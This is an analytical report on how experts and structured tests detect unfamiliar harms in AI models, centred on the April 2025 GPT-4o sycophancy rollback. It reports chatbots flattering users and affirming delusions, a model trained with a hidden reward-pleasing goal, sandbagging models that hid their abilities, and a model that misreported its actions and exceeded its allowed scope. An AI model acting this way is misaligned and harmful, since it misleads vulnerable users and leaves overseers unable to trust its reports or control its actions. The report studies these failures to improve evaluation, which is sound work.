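In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about AI and epidemics. The median expert in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

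Most participants expected models to reach that standard only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that, on the same test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

The institute later found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which access to AI models produced no measurable benefit. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

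| Who predicted | With the internet only | With AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, but mostly for a reason unrelated to AI. They overestimated the novices who had only the internet by 23 percentage points, and then added 10 points for the models. The superforecasters were nearly right about the novices and erred mainly about the models. The virologists' error fits the idea that skilled people forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the difference between their predictions and everyone else's was not statistically significant (p = 0.065 with AI models and 0.179 without), so it may also be due to chance.

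Experts thus underestimated the models on a written test and overestimated them in laboratory work, so a simple correction such as "assume that experts are too cautious" would have made one set of predictions worse. In both settings, the experts had no feedback from earlier cases to learn from.

Again, nobody rated an output. A virologist who misjudges when a model will pass a test may still recognise dangerous instructions at once. But predictions affect recognition indirectly, because companies use them to decide what to test for and when. If planners had relied on the median forecast, they might have postponed tests of virology troubleshooting by five years.

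### A warning that came before the cases

Experts sometimes foresee a new kind of harm. In August 2023, when there were no verified cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger or feed delusions in vulnerable people. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, explains the reasoning. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows it is a machine, and this tension might unsettle someone prone to psychosis, particularly if the chatbot agrees with far-fetched ideas. Østergaard imagined one user who believed a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another who thought he had used it to devise a plan to save the planet.

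By mid-2025 users, relatives and journalists were writing to Østergaard about episodes that resembled his examples, and he published a second editorial subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, retells the case of a 56-year-old American whose use of ChatGPT became increasingly delusional within a few months. When he said he felt watched, the chatbot told him he was right. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that Østergaard later led a study that searched thousands of Danish patient records and found cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs or encouraged self-harm.

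These cases don't establish that chatbots cause psychosis. If about 25 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, about 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would have one even if chatbots were harmless, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim. Østergaard was clearly right that chatbots would sometimes affirm delusions and that clinicians would meet patients who had experienced this.

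One success also isn't enough to calculate a hit rate. Psychiatrists and others have issued many warnings about new technology, and nobody has kept a list of the ones that proved wrong. Still, his warning was more than a lucky guess, because he described a mechanism in advance and the later cases resembled it.

He reasoned from what he knew about patients to what a new kind of machine might do to them, rather than reading a set of outputs and sensing that something was wrong. This reasoning is a different skill from fast recognition, and an expert may be good at one and poor at the other. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists disagreed most about the replies that might reinforce hallucinations, even though the profession already knew that agreeing with a psychotic belief is risky.

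Researchers began structured testing for AI psychosis after the harm had been named. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and one, by Yeung and colleagues, tested models. Yeung's team simulated users whose messages grew steadily more delusional, and found that chatbots were particularly likely to reinforce a delusion that the user only hinted at. Planned variation reveals this kind of weakness, which a clinician reading a few alarming transcripts might miss. Elaine Shen and colleagues followed in March 2026 with a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. According to Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, popular chatbots tended to give inappropriate or unhelpful replies to messages with signs of psychosis.

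About two years passed between the warning and the first tests. Østergaard had the expertise to identify the category of harm, but identifying it could protect users only if a developer added it to a test plan.

### Whether structure does better

In some structured tests, testers look for anything wrong with a model, not only the harms listed in a plan. The 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues is the best-known example with human auditors. Anthropic had trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model's training documents described odd preferences in these programs, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and the model acted on them. Each answer was at most peculiar, and only the purpose that many of them shared was worrying.

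None of the four teams knew any of this. The three that succeeded could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This suggests that access mattered more than intuition or a fixed plan, though the evidence is weak because only one team lacked that access. The exercise combined structured scoring with open-ended search, since the organisers set the question and knew the answer but the teams chose their own methods.

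Searching the training data worked partly because it described the reward models' odd preferences in plain language. Searching would probably fail on number sequences like those used by Cloud and colleagues, which contain nothing for a reader to find.

Later audits have mostly used AI agents in place of people, with mixed results. In *AuditBench*, a standard set of test instructions helped the investigating agent with some planted behaviours and hindered it with others. Auditors may also fail when they know that a problem exists. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and a second team could not reliably identify which. Training the models on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well, which made the two kinds of model hard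 to tell apart.

Fixed tests can also miss a harm that has only recently become familiar. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. The treated models passed general safety tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training material. A developer who ran only the general tests would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

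Looking inside the model can partly address the difficulty of recognising unfamiliar harm. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that researchers have found a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the misalignment. Adding it to a normal model caused up to half of the answers to be misaligned, and removing it restored good behaviour. However, they found the direction by comparing bad answers with good ones, so somebody had to recognise the bad answers first.

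Structured red teaming helps most clearly when the harm is a pattern across many outputs, as with STAR's findings on race and gender. Its advantage is much less clear for a new category of harm. No single procedure would have exposed the model that Marks and colleagues studied. The psychiatric example suggests that someone who understands the likely victims may think of the category first, and planned tests can then measure how often the harm occurs.

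### Which kind of unfamiliarity each result covers

An unfamiliar harm may be a new instance of a known harm, a new category of harm, or a pattern visible only across many outputs or over time. The studies cover these three types very unevenly, and the ones from other fields apply only by analogy.

| Result | Kind of unfamiliarity | What people or programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in lung scans | New category, by analogy | Searched images |
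| Chess players and smothered mate | New instance of something known, by analogy | Solved a problem |
| Rare tools and luggage items | None, since the targets were known but rare | Searched images |
| Traits passed on through number lists | Pattern across many outputs | Inspected outputs |
| Survey on emergent misalignment | New category | Predicted |
| Biology experts' forecasts, 2025 | None, since the harm was known and its timing uncertain | Predicted |
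| Forecasts of the novice trial | None, since the harm was known and its size uncertain | Predicted |
| Østergaard's warning | New category, which develops over long conversations | Predicted |
| Later tests of chatbots and delusions | New instances of a harm that now had a name | Tested models |
| Audit by Marks and colleagues | Pattern across many outputs | Searched a model and its training data |
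| Sandbagging audit | Pattern across many outputs, of a kind the auditors knew about | Searched models |
| Misalignment hidden from general tests | New instance of a known harm | Ran fixed tests |

No row has trained raters judging outputs that contain a new category of harm, which is the situation the argument about expert intuition concerns. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, and hid in one of them either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Researchers could adapt this experiment by giving raters a normal batch of AI replies that includes a few with a harm no policy mentions. Half of the raters would check the replies against their usual policies, and the other half would report anything that struck them as wrong. Comparing the two groups would show whether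 raters miss such harms because they lack the knowledge to see them or because their instructions direct their attention elsewhere.

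## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests had looked good and users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing or agreeing with users ahead of the truth or their own interests. No other release has such a detailed public record of expert impressions conflicting with formal tests.

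Most of that record comes from two accounts. The first is OpenAI's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The second is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What went wrong in training

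OpenAI updates its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone, so the problem may have appeared only when engineers combined them.

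The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious examples from users. One person reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

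OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

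### Four kinds of review

OpenAI had four ways of reviewing an update before release.

| Review | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Spot checks and expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experts who used it | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
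| Safety evaluations | Mostly help that a malicious user might get, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec thoroughly did the vibe checks. They spent a good deal of time with each new model and judged whether its answers felt helpful, respectful and true to the Spec. OpenAI describes this as partly a matter of "judgment and taste". Unlike most trained raters, the designers judged a model's manner across many conversations. According to the conditional view of intuition, people can learn to notice a change in manner but have little chance to learn how much it matters.

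The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned attackers and were not designed for users seeking reassurance about a bad decision. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, though mainly to track progress, and it had no release test for sycophancy. It did red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, but mentions none for this update. The case therefore compares expert impressions with fixed tests and user trials, and is weak evidence about how effective structured red teaming would have been.

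The user trial had a more serious defect than a missing category, because it measured approval. Sycophancy wins approval, so it would have raised the scores. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The trial also counted thumbs-up clicks, which training had already rewarded, so that measure could not serve as an independent check on the training signal.

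### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says he thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers' vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic to the company. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to consider, and points out that researchers are used to trusting measurements over a gut feeling.

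The two main accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

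Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally but nobody recorded it as a test result. OpenAI may also have understated how specific the warning was. If the testers named sycophancy before the launch, they recognised the harm and reported it, and the failure lay with the people who decided to release the update anyway.

### Two readings of the case

Supporters of trained raters can argue that the testers sensed a harm that the metrics had no category for. OpenAI concluded that they "were picking up on a blind spot" in its other tests. Like Klein's fire lieutenant, they may have noticed that something was wrong before they could explain it. Their concern with tone and style was relevant, since excessive praise is largely a matter of tone. Part of the danger was also new to OpenAI, which says it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal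 advice.

Supporters of planned testing can reply that the harm was largely known but OpenAI had not tested for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on a test of its own.

The Model Spec, as quoted by Georgetown Law, says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. To check this, a tester could ask factual questions neutrally, ask them again with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answers change. To test for flattery, they could submit the same business plan once as their own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

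OpenAI had earlier warnings. In March 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. Five years earlier, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, had tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

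The second reading better fits the evidence about what kind of harm this was. Sycophancy was a familiar harm that was missing only from the test plan, and the testers had absorbed a document that described it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that experts can recognise harms outside their training, but it does support the more modest claim that they can notice a known fault that nobody has built a test for.

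Spotting this fault may not have required expertise either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), people had begun to notice the excessive praise by the weekend after the release. Ordinary users in the trial had not objected, but many of their ratings were of single answers. A single compliment is pleasant, and people may become suspicious only after seeing several.

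### What one case leaves unknown

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers felt the same way about updates that proved harmless. Lambert writes that weird models are common in AI development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one. People can end up trying to persuade themselves that a model is good or bad.

Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, two of them harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about both. Their unease is right half the time if they also feel uneasy about two of the 18 harmless updates, but only 18% of the time (two out of 11) if they feel uneasy about nine. The April update fits either case, so we can't tell from it how often testers' unease is right. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, so even a complete record of them would be a small sample, though the testers' views on versions it never released would help.

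The case also looks more persuasive than it is because of how it became public. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts because the release failed. If users had kept liking the update, the company would have had no reason to write a long explanation, and the testers might have forgotten their doubts. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but one memorable anecdote cannot show how often that is true.

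The testers may also have missed sycophancy in an earlier update. The version that OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Neither they nor OpenAI mentions any objection from the testers before GG's release. If the testers raised none, they flagged one sycophantic update in their vibe checks but passed another. Testers who compare each version only with the one before it could easily miss a change that builds up gradually.

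The possible miss with GG may have mattered more than the hit with HH, because HH was available for only about four days and GG then became the default again. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe such conversations continuing throughout the spring and summer, so HH alone cannot explain them.

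OpenAI's account also omits how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them and what exactly they said. The company's admission that it overruled them is credible because it is embarrassing. Its claim that hands-on testers had not flagged sycophancy deserves more caution, because it makes the decision look more reasonable and the Times' sources partly contradict it.

OpenAI's files may contain better evidence. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects. The testers' original comments would show whether they named the problem. Their comments on other updates would be even more useful, because estimating their false-alarm rate requires cases in which nothing went wrong.

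### What became of the promised changes

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests and, in some cases, let users opt in to an early "alpha" trial. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. At the end of July, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

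The sycophancy test appeared in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which scored models on fixed messages that resembled real use. Lower scores were better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

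However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model trained on such a score may learn to score well without its behaviour improving as much. If the published results came from a similar scorer, they could exaggerate the improvement.

Outside studies are therefore more informative, and they also found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two of them, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less prone to feed users' possible delusions or make them rely on it too heavily.

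A closely related harm stayed out of the release tests for longer. In May 2025 OpenAI said that it was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but had not yet made that work part of its release process. GPT-5 launched in August, still without such a test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from late October, introduced one, along with a test of replies to users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company ran both on the August model in retrospect:

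| Share of replies within policy | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the August tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the figures do not mean that half or more of such replies in ordinary use were bad. Choosing those cases lowers the older model's score and exaggerates the improvement, because almost any different model would do better on questions chosen for the old one's failures. Still, the delay repeats the pattern of April, when the company had named a risk but released a model without testing for it.

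OpenAI has given early access to some later models, though not always to the people it had described. Its executives told Fortune (2025) that "Alpha customers" had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its release in December 2025. Those they named were businesses, including the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion. Business customers may be good at finding errors in documents, but they are less likely to discover how a chatbot responds to a lonely person.

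### Later releases

No public account describes OpenAI holding back a release since April 2025 because testers had an unexplained sense that something was wrong, or launching one despite it. The nearest case is GPT-5.2, which the company released after declaring a "code red" over competition. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* relays a report that some employees wanted to delay the release to improve the model, but does not say that anyone thought it harmful. An OpenAI executive told Fortune that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its timing.

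GPT-4o remained popular and hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, quickly restored it for paying users after they protested, and shut it down in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives declining use as the official reason. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

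OpenAI became more willing to slow down in 2026, though for different reasons. In August it paused parts of its work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform.

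With GPT-6.1 Astra, as with GPT-4o, OpenAI had to weigh a safety concern against improvements elsewhere. The model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but the company decided that this was not enough. This time, the people with concerns had measurements to support them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately.

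## Ways to combine expert judgement with structured tests

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had testers who were uneasy and test results that were good, but apparently no agreed procedure for resolving such conflicts. There are at least five procedures for combining expert judgement with structured tests. Some come from AI developers, and others from forecasting, ecology and web page moderation. Nobody appears to have compared all five on the same model.

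| Procedure | What people do | What the organisers fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Explore first, then write tests | Specialists probe the model freely and describe what they find | How findings become tests that run on every new version |
| Automated search with expert review | Specialists read a sample of the outputs | How a program generates, scores and samples outputs |
| Independent ratings before discussion | Several specialists rate an output and explain their ratings alone | The order of rating, discussion and second rating |
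| Payment for confident mistakes | Outsiders look for harms that an automated judge calls safe | What earns money, and who confirms it |
| A flag that triggers a test | A tester reports unease without having to explain it | What happens after a flag |

### Exploring first and writing tests afterwards

A small group of specialists probes the model before reading the test plan or any scores. They save every conversation and note what bothered them. The organisers then sort the notes into suspected kinds of failure, and someone writes a rule for each kind, with examples of outputs that count as that failure and outputs that don't. Finally, a program produces many variations of the original prompts, and the developer runs the resulting test on each new version of the model.

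The specialists should test first because a plan can narrow their search. In the chess experiments, strong players kept looking at the squares that mattered for a familiar win while believing they were searching for a different win. Testers who have just read a list of 20 risk areas may have similar trouble looking elsewhere.

Microsoft's red team works roughly this way, exploring first and then running structured tests. Tests for chatbots that reinforce delusions also came after a psychiatrist's warning. Both examples are successes, so they can't show how often experts explore and find nothing or the wrong thing.

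Turning a specialist's impression into a rule can go wrong in many ways, but organisers can check the rule with very little extra work by testing it on examples that were not used to write it. Suppose specialists find 30 replies that give subtly controlling advice about relationships. The test writers draft their rule from 20 of these and keep ten aside. If the finished test flags only four of the ten, it has probably captured a surface feature, such as frequent use of the word "should", and missed much of what the specialists noticed.

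Mistakes in the examples given to a model can also lower its accuracy. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google language model now long outdated, whether comments broke a policy. They accompanied each comment with five similar ones and human raters' verdicts on them. Reversing one of the five verdicts reduced accuracy by between two and five percentage points on each of the four policies. Newer models may be less affected, but a test for a new kind of harm will usually start from a handful of examples, and nobody will yet be sure that all of them are labelled correctly.

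A finished test also loses value over time. Developers may train a model to do well on it, as OpenAI may have done when it used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The specialists therefore need to explore each major new model afresh, and the developer should keep some versions of each test out of training.

### Automated search with expert review

A program can also search for harmful outputs by attacking the model. An automated judge scores the outputs, and specialists read them. ARES gave biology specialists hundreds of conversations instead of a median of five. At Anthropic, a human auditor identified three saboteur models mainly by reading the conversations that an agent had scored highest.

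Specialists who read only the outputs that the judge flags never see the harmful ones it misses. Suppose a program produces 100,000 outputs. The judge flags 1,000, including 400 harmful ones, and passes the other 99,000, including 300 harmful ones. The specialists have time to read 600. If they read only flagged outputs, they will confirm about 240 harms and find none of the 300 that the judge passed.

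If the specialists read 300 flagged outputs and 300 chosen at random from the rest, they will confirm about 120 harms in the first group and, on average, 0.9 in the second. Each harmful output in the random sample represents 330 in the whole set. If the specialists find exactly one, the judge probably missed between 8 and 1,800 harmful outputs. That range is too wide to be a useful measurement, but the one output could reveal a kind of harm the judge cannot detect. A third sample, of outputs the judge rated strange but not harmful, may be more productive, since Anthropic's auditor found many of the most useful conversations because they seemed odd.

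Google tried an early form of this division of labour on user comments. Thomas and colleagues used a live queue in which human raters check user reports of content that may violate any of more than 20 policies. About 90% of these reports are wrong. Over 30 days, a model classified a random sample of 2,700 items alongside the raters, without affecting any decisions. At a setting that kept 95.1% of the violations in the queue, it could have removed 41.5% of the queue.

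If 100 of 1,000 such reports were about real violations, the model would remove 415 reports, including about five of the violations. The raters would read the other 585, of which 95 would be violations, so the share of violations would rise from 10% to 16%. This would reduce the raters' work, but by less than the team's simulations suggested. In the simulations, the model checked one policy at a time and removed 85% to 99% of harmless comments at about the same setting. On the live queue, where one simplified prompt had to cover every policy and users had already picked out the items as suspicious, it removed about 46% by this calculation. A developer should therefore measure an automated judge on the outputs it will screen.

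Thomas and colleagues also had the model help raters by highlighting the words that led to its classification. The raters' recall (hit rate) rose by 9 percentage points and their precision (the share of their flags that were correct) by 11, while their speed did not change. However, the raters had volunteered to use the feature and were compared with their own work in the previous two weeks, so a change in the material or in their motivation might explain part of the gain.

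The model could also help find human mistakes. In the simulations, its ratings differed from the raters' on 7.4% of 80,000 decisions, and researchers reviewed 400 of these disagreements. Depending on the policy, they agreed with the raters in 43% to 52% of cases and with the model in 34% to 49%. They lacked the context to decide the rest. The researchers were not trained raters, but the nearly even split suggests that it is worth having another person review disagreements.

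That rule never reopens a case that the person and the model both get wrong, and both are likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar harm. Thomas and colleagues warn that a model may not recognise a threat that appeared after its training, and that its explanations may bias raters towards agreeing with it. In the experiment with the AI shopping assistant, students who could see the AI's verdict before submitting their own nearly always recorded the same failure. Specialists should therefore give their verdict before seeing the judge's score.

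### Independent ratings with written reasons

Specialists can influence each other, just as a model can influence them. To address this, people who study expert judgement have long collected opinions separately before any discussion. The best-known method is Delphi, which researchers at the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire alone, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers without names, and they revise their answers over several rounds.

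The IDEA protocol, which ecologists and forecasting researchers developed much later, adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". A team rating AI outputs could adapt it as follows:

1. Each specialist reads the output alone and gives the lowest plausible severity, the highest plausible severity and a best estimate, with written reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates the ratings and reasons without names.
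3. The group discusses what the question means and what evidence some of them overlooked. Nobody has to agree.
4. Each specialist rates the output again in private.
5. The facilitator combines the second ratings and keeps both rounds on file.

Discussion comes after the first rating because it tends to give people the same errors, which averaging cannot remove. If each pair of raters' errors has a correlation of ρ, then k raters are worth only

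k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Five raters whose errors are unrelated count as five. If talking first raises the correlation to 0.5, they count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, and the organisation has paid for five opinions and received fewer than two.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and seeing and discussing other people's answers improved the estimates further. Part of the benefit came from removing ambiguity in the questions, which is encouraging for rating work, where ambiguous rubrics cause much of the disagreement. Unlike the reef predictions, however, ratings of harmful outputs often can't be checked against a correct answer.

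Agreement among experts at the end of a Delphi process is weak evidence that they are right. In an early Delphi exercise, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody ever found out whether the later answers were more accurate.

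When experts rate the same outputs again after exchanging reasons, the change in their scores may be more informative than the final average. Two of the three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies seem to have applied different halves of one rule about disclaimers. If their scores had moved closer together after such an exchange, that would have suggested that the rule was badly worded and a new rubric was needed. If their scores had stayed apart, that would have suggested a lasting difference in values, and whoever sets the policy would have needed to decide. STAR's arbitration also used written reasons, but the original annotators did not rate the dialogue again.

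The procedure is slow. If five specialists each spend 15 minutes on an output in each of the two rating rounds, the ratings take two and a half hours of their combined time, not counting the discussion. A developer could use this procedure for disputed or very serious outputs, but not for thousands of ordinary ones.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Automated judges are most dangerous when they are confident and wrong, because nobody checks them. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a game they designed to find such mistakes. They had built classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages with adult content or hate speech, and they invited people on a crowdsourcing site to submit pages that a classifier would get wrong. Each submission earned a small fee, and other workers checked what the page contained. If the classifier had been wrong,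 the submitter also earned a bonus, which increased with the classifier's confidence.

They compared this with having workers check pages sampled from across the classifier's range of scores. For adult content, these checks found errors in 16% of pages, while the game found them in just over 25% of submissions. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The classifier also tended to have been confident about the errors found through the game. These rates do not show which approach takes less time per error, because someone may search for a long time before submitting a page, whereas a sampled page takes moments to check.

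A developer could apply the same idea to an automated judge of model outputs. Suppose that the judge gives each output a probability of being harmful, and that specialists who haven't seen the score confirm real harms. The developer could pay

bonus = $100 × (1 − the judge's probability of harm)

An output confirmed as harmful would earn its finder $98 if the judge had rated it 2% likely to be harmful, and $40 if the judge had rated it 60% likely. This rewards people for finding harms that the developer's own scoring misses, including harms in replies to innocent questions, whereas ordinary bug bounties often reward people for getting past safeguards.

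Once somebody earns a bonus for finding a failure, others will submit small variations of it, so the bonus should fall sharply after the first report of each kind. People will also concentrate on failures that are quick to find. A developer could not safely invite the public to look for failures involving weapons, and would have to use a small group of vetted specialists. The number of reports does not measure how common a failure is in everyday use.

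The rules should let people submit a harm that fits no existing category, provided they explain who would suffer it and how. If the specialists who confirm reports must match each one to an existing category, they will reject the unfamiliar harms that the game is meant to find.

### Letting an unexplained flag trigger a test

Testers sometimes feel uneasy about a model and cannot explain why. How much that should count depends on three numbers, which nobody has measured for AI testers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of updates have a serious fault that the standard tests miss, and that a tester feels uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty and the tester flags 30 of them. The tester also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. That makes 125 flags, of which 30, or 24%, are correct. In symbols:

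P(fault, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

A 24% chance of a serious fault is too high to ignore, but a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that an update is faulty, since about three in four flags would be false alarms. It makes sense to run a further test aimed at whatever caused the concern. The table shows how the probability changes if this test catches 80% of real faults and wrongly fails 5% of sound updates.

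| What is known | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the standard tests | 5% |
| The tester did not flag the update | 2% |
| The tester flagged it | 24% |
| The tester flagged it and it failed the targeted test | 83% |
| The tester flagged it and it passed the targeted test | 6% |

If a tester flags an update and a targeted test then finds no problem, the update is about as risky as it was before the flag, so the developer can release it on the usual terms. This holds only if the test covers what the tester noticed. If the tester dislikes the model's tone and the developer checks its answers about chemistry, the risk is still 24%.

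To make that mismatch less likely, the tester should record the flag before seeing any scores, attach the conversations that prompted it and mark roughly where they began to feel uneasy. Someone else then reads the conversations, looks for what they have in common and writes down two or three possible faults. For each fault, the developer decides which result would delay the release, then compares the new and old versions on matched prompts. With GPT-4o, a complaint about exaggerated validation could have led the developer to compare, in a day or two, how warmly each version praised a good and a bad business plan.

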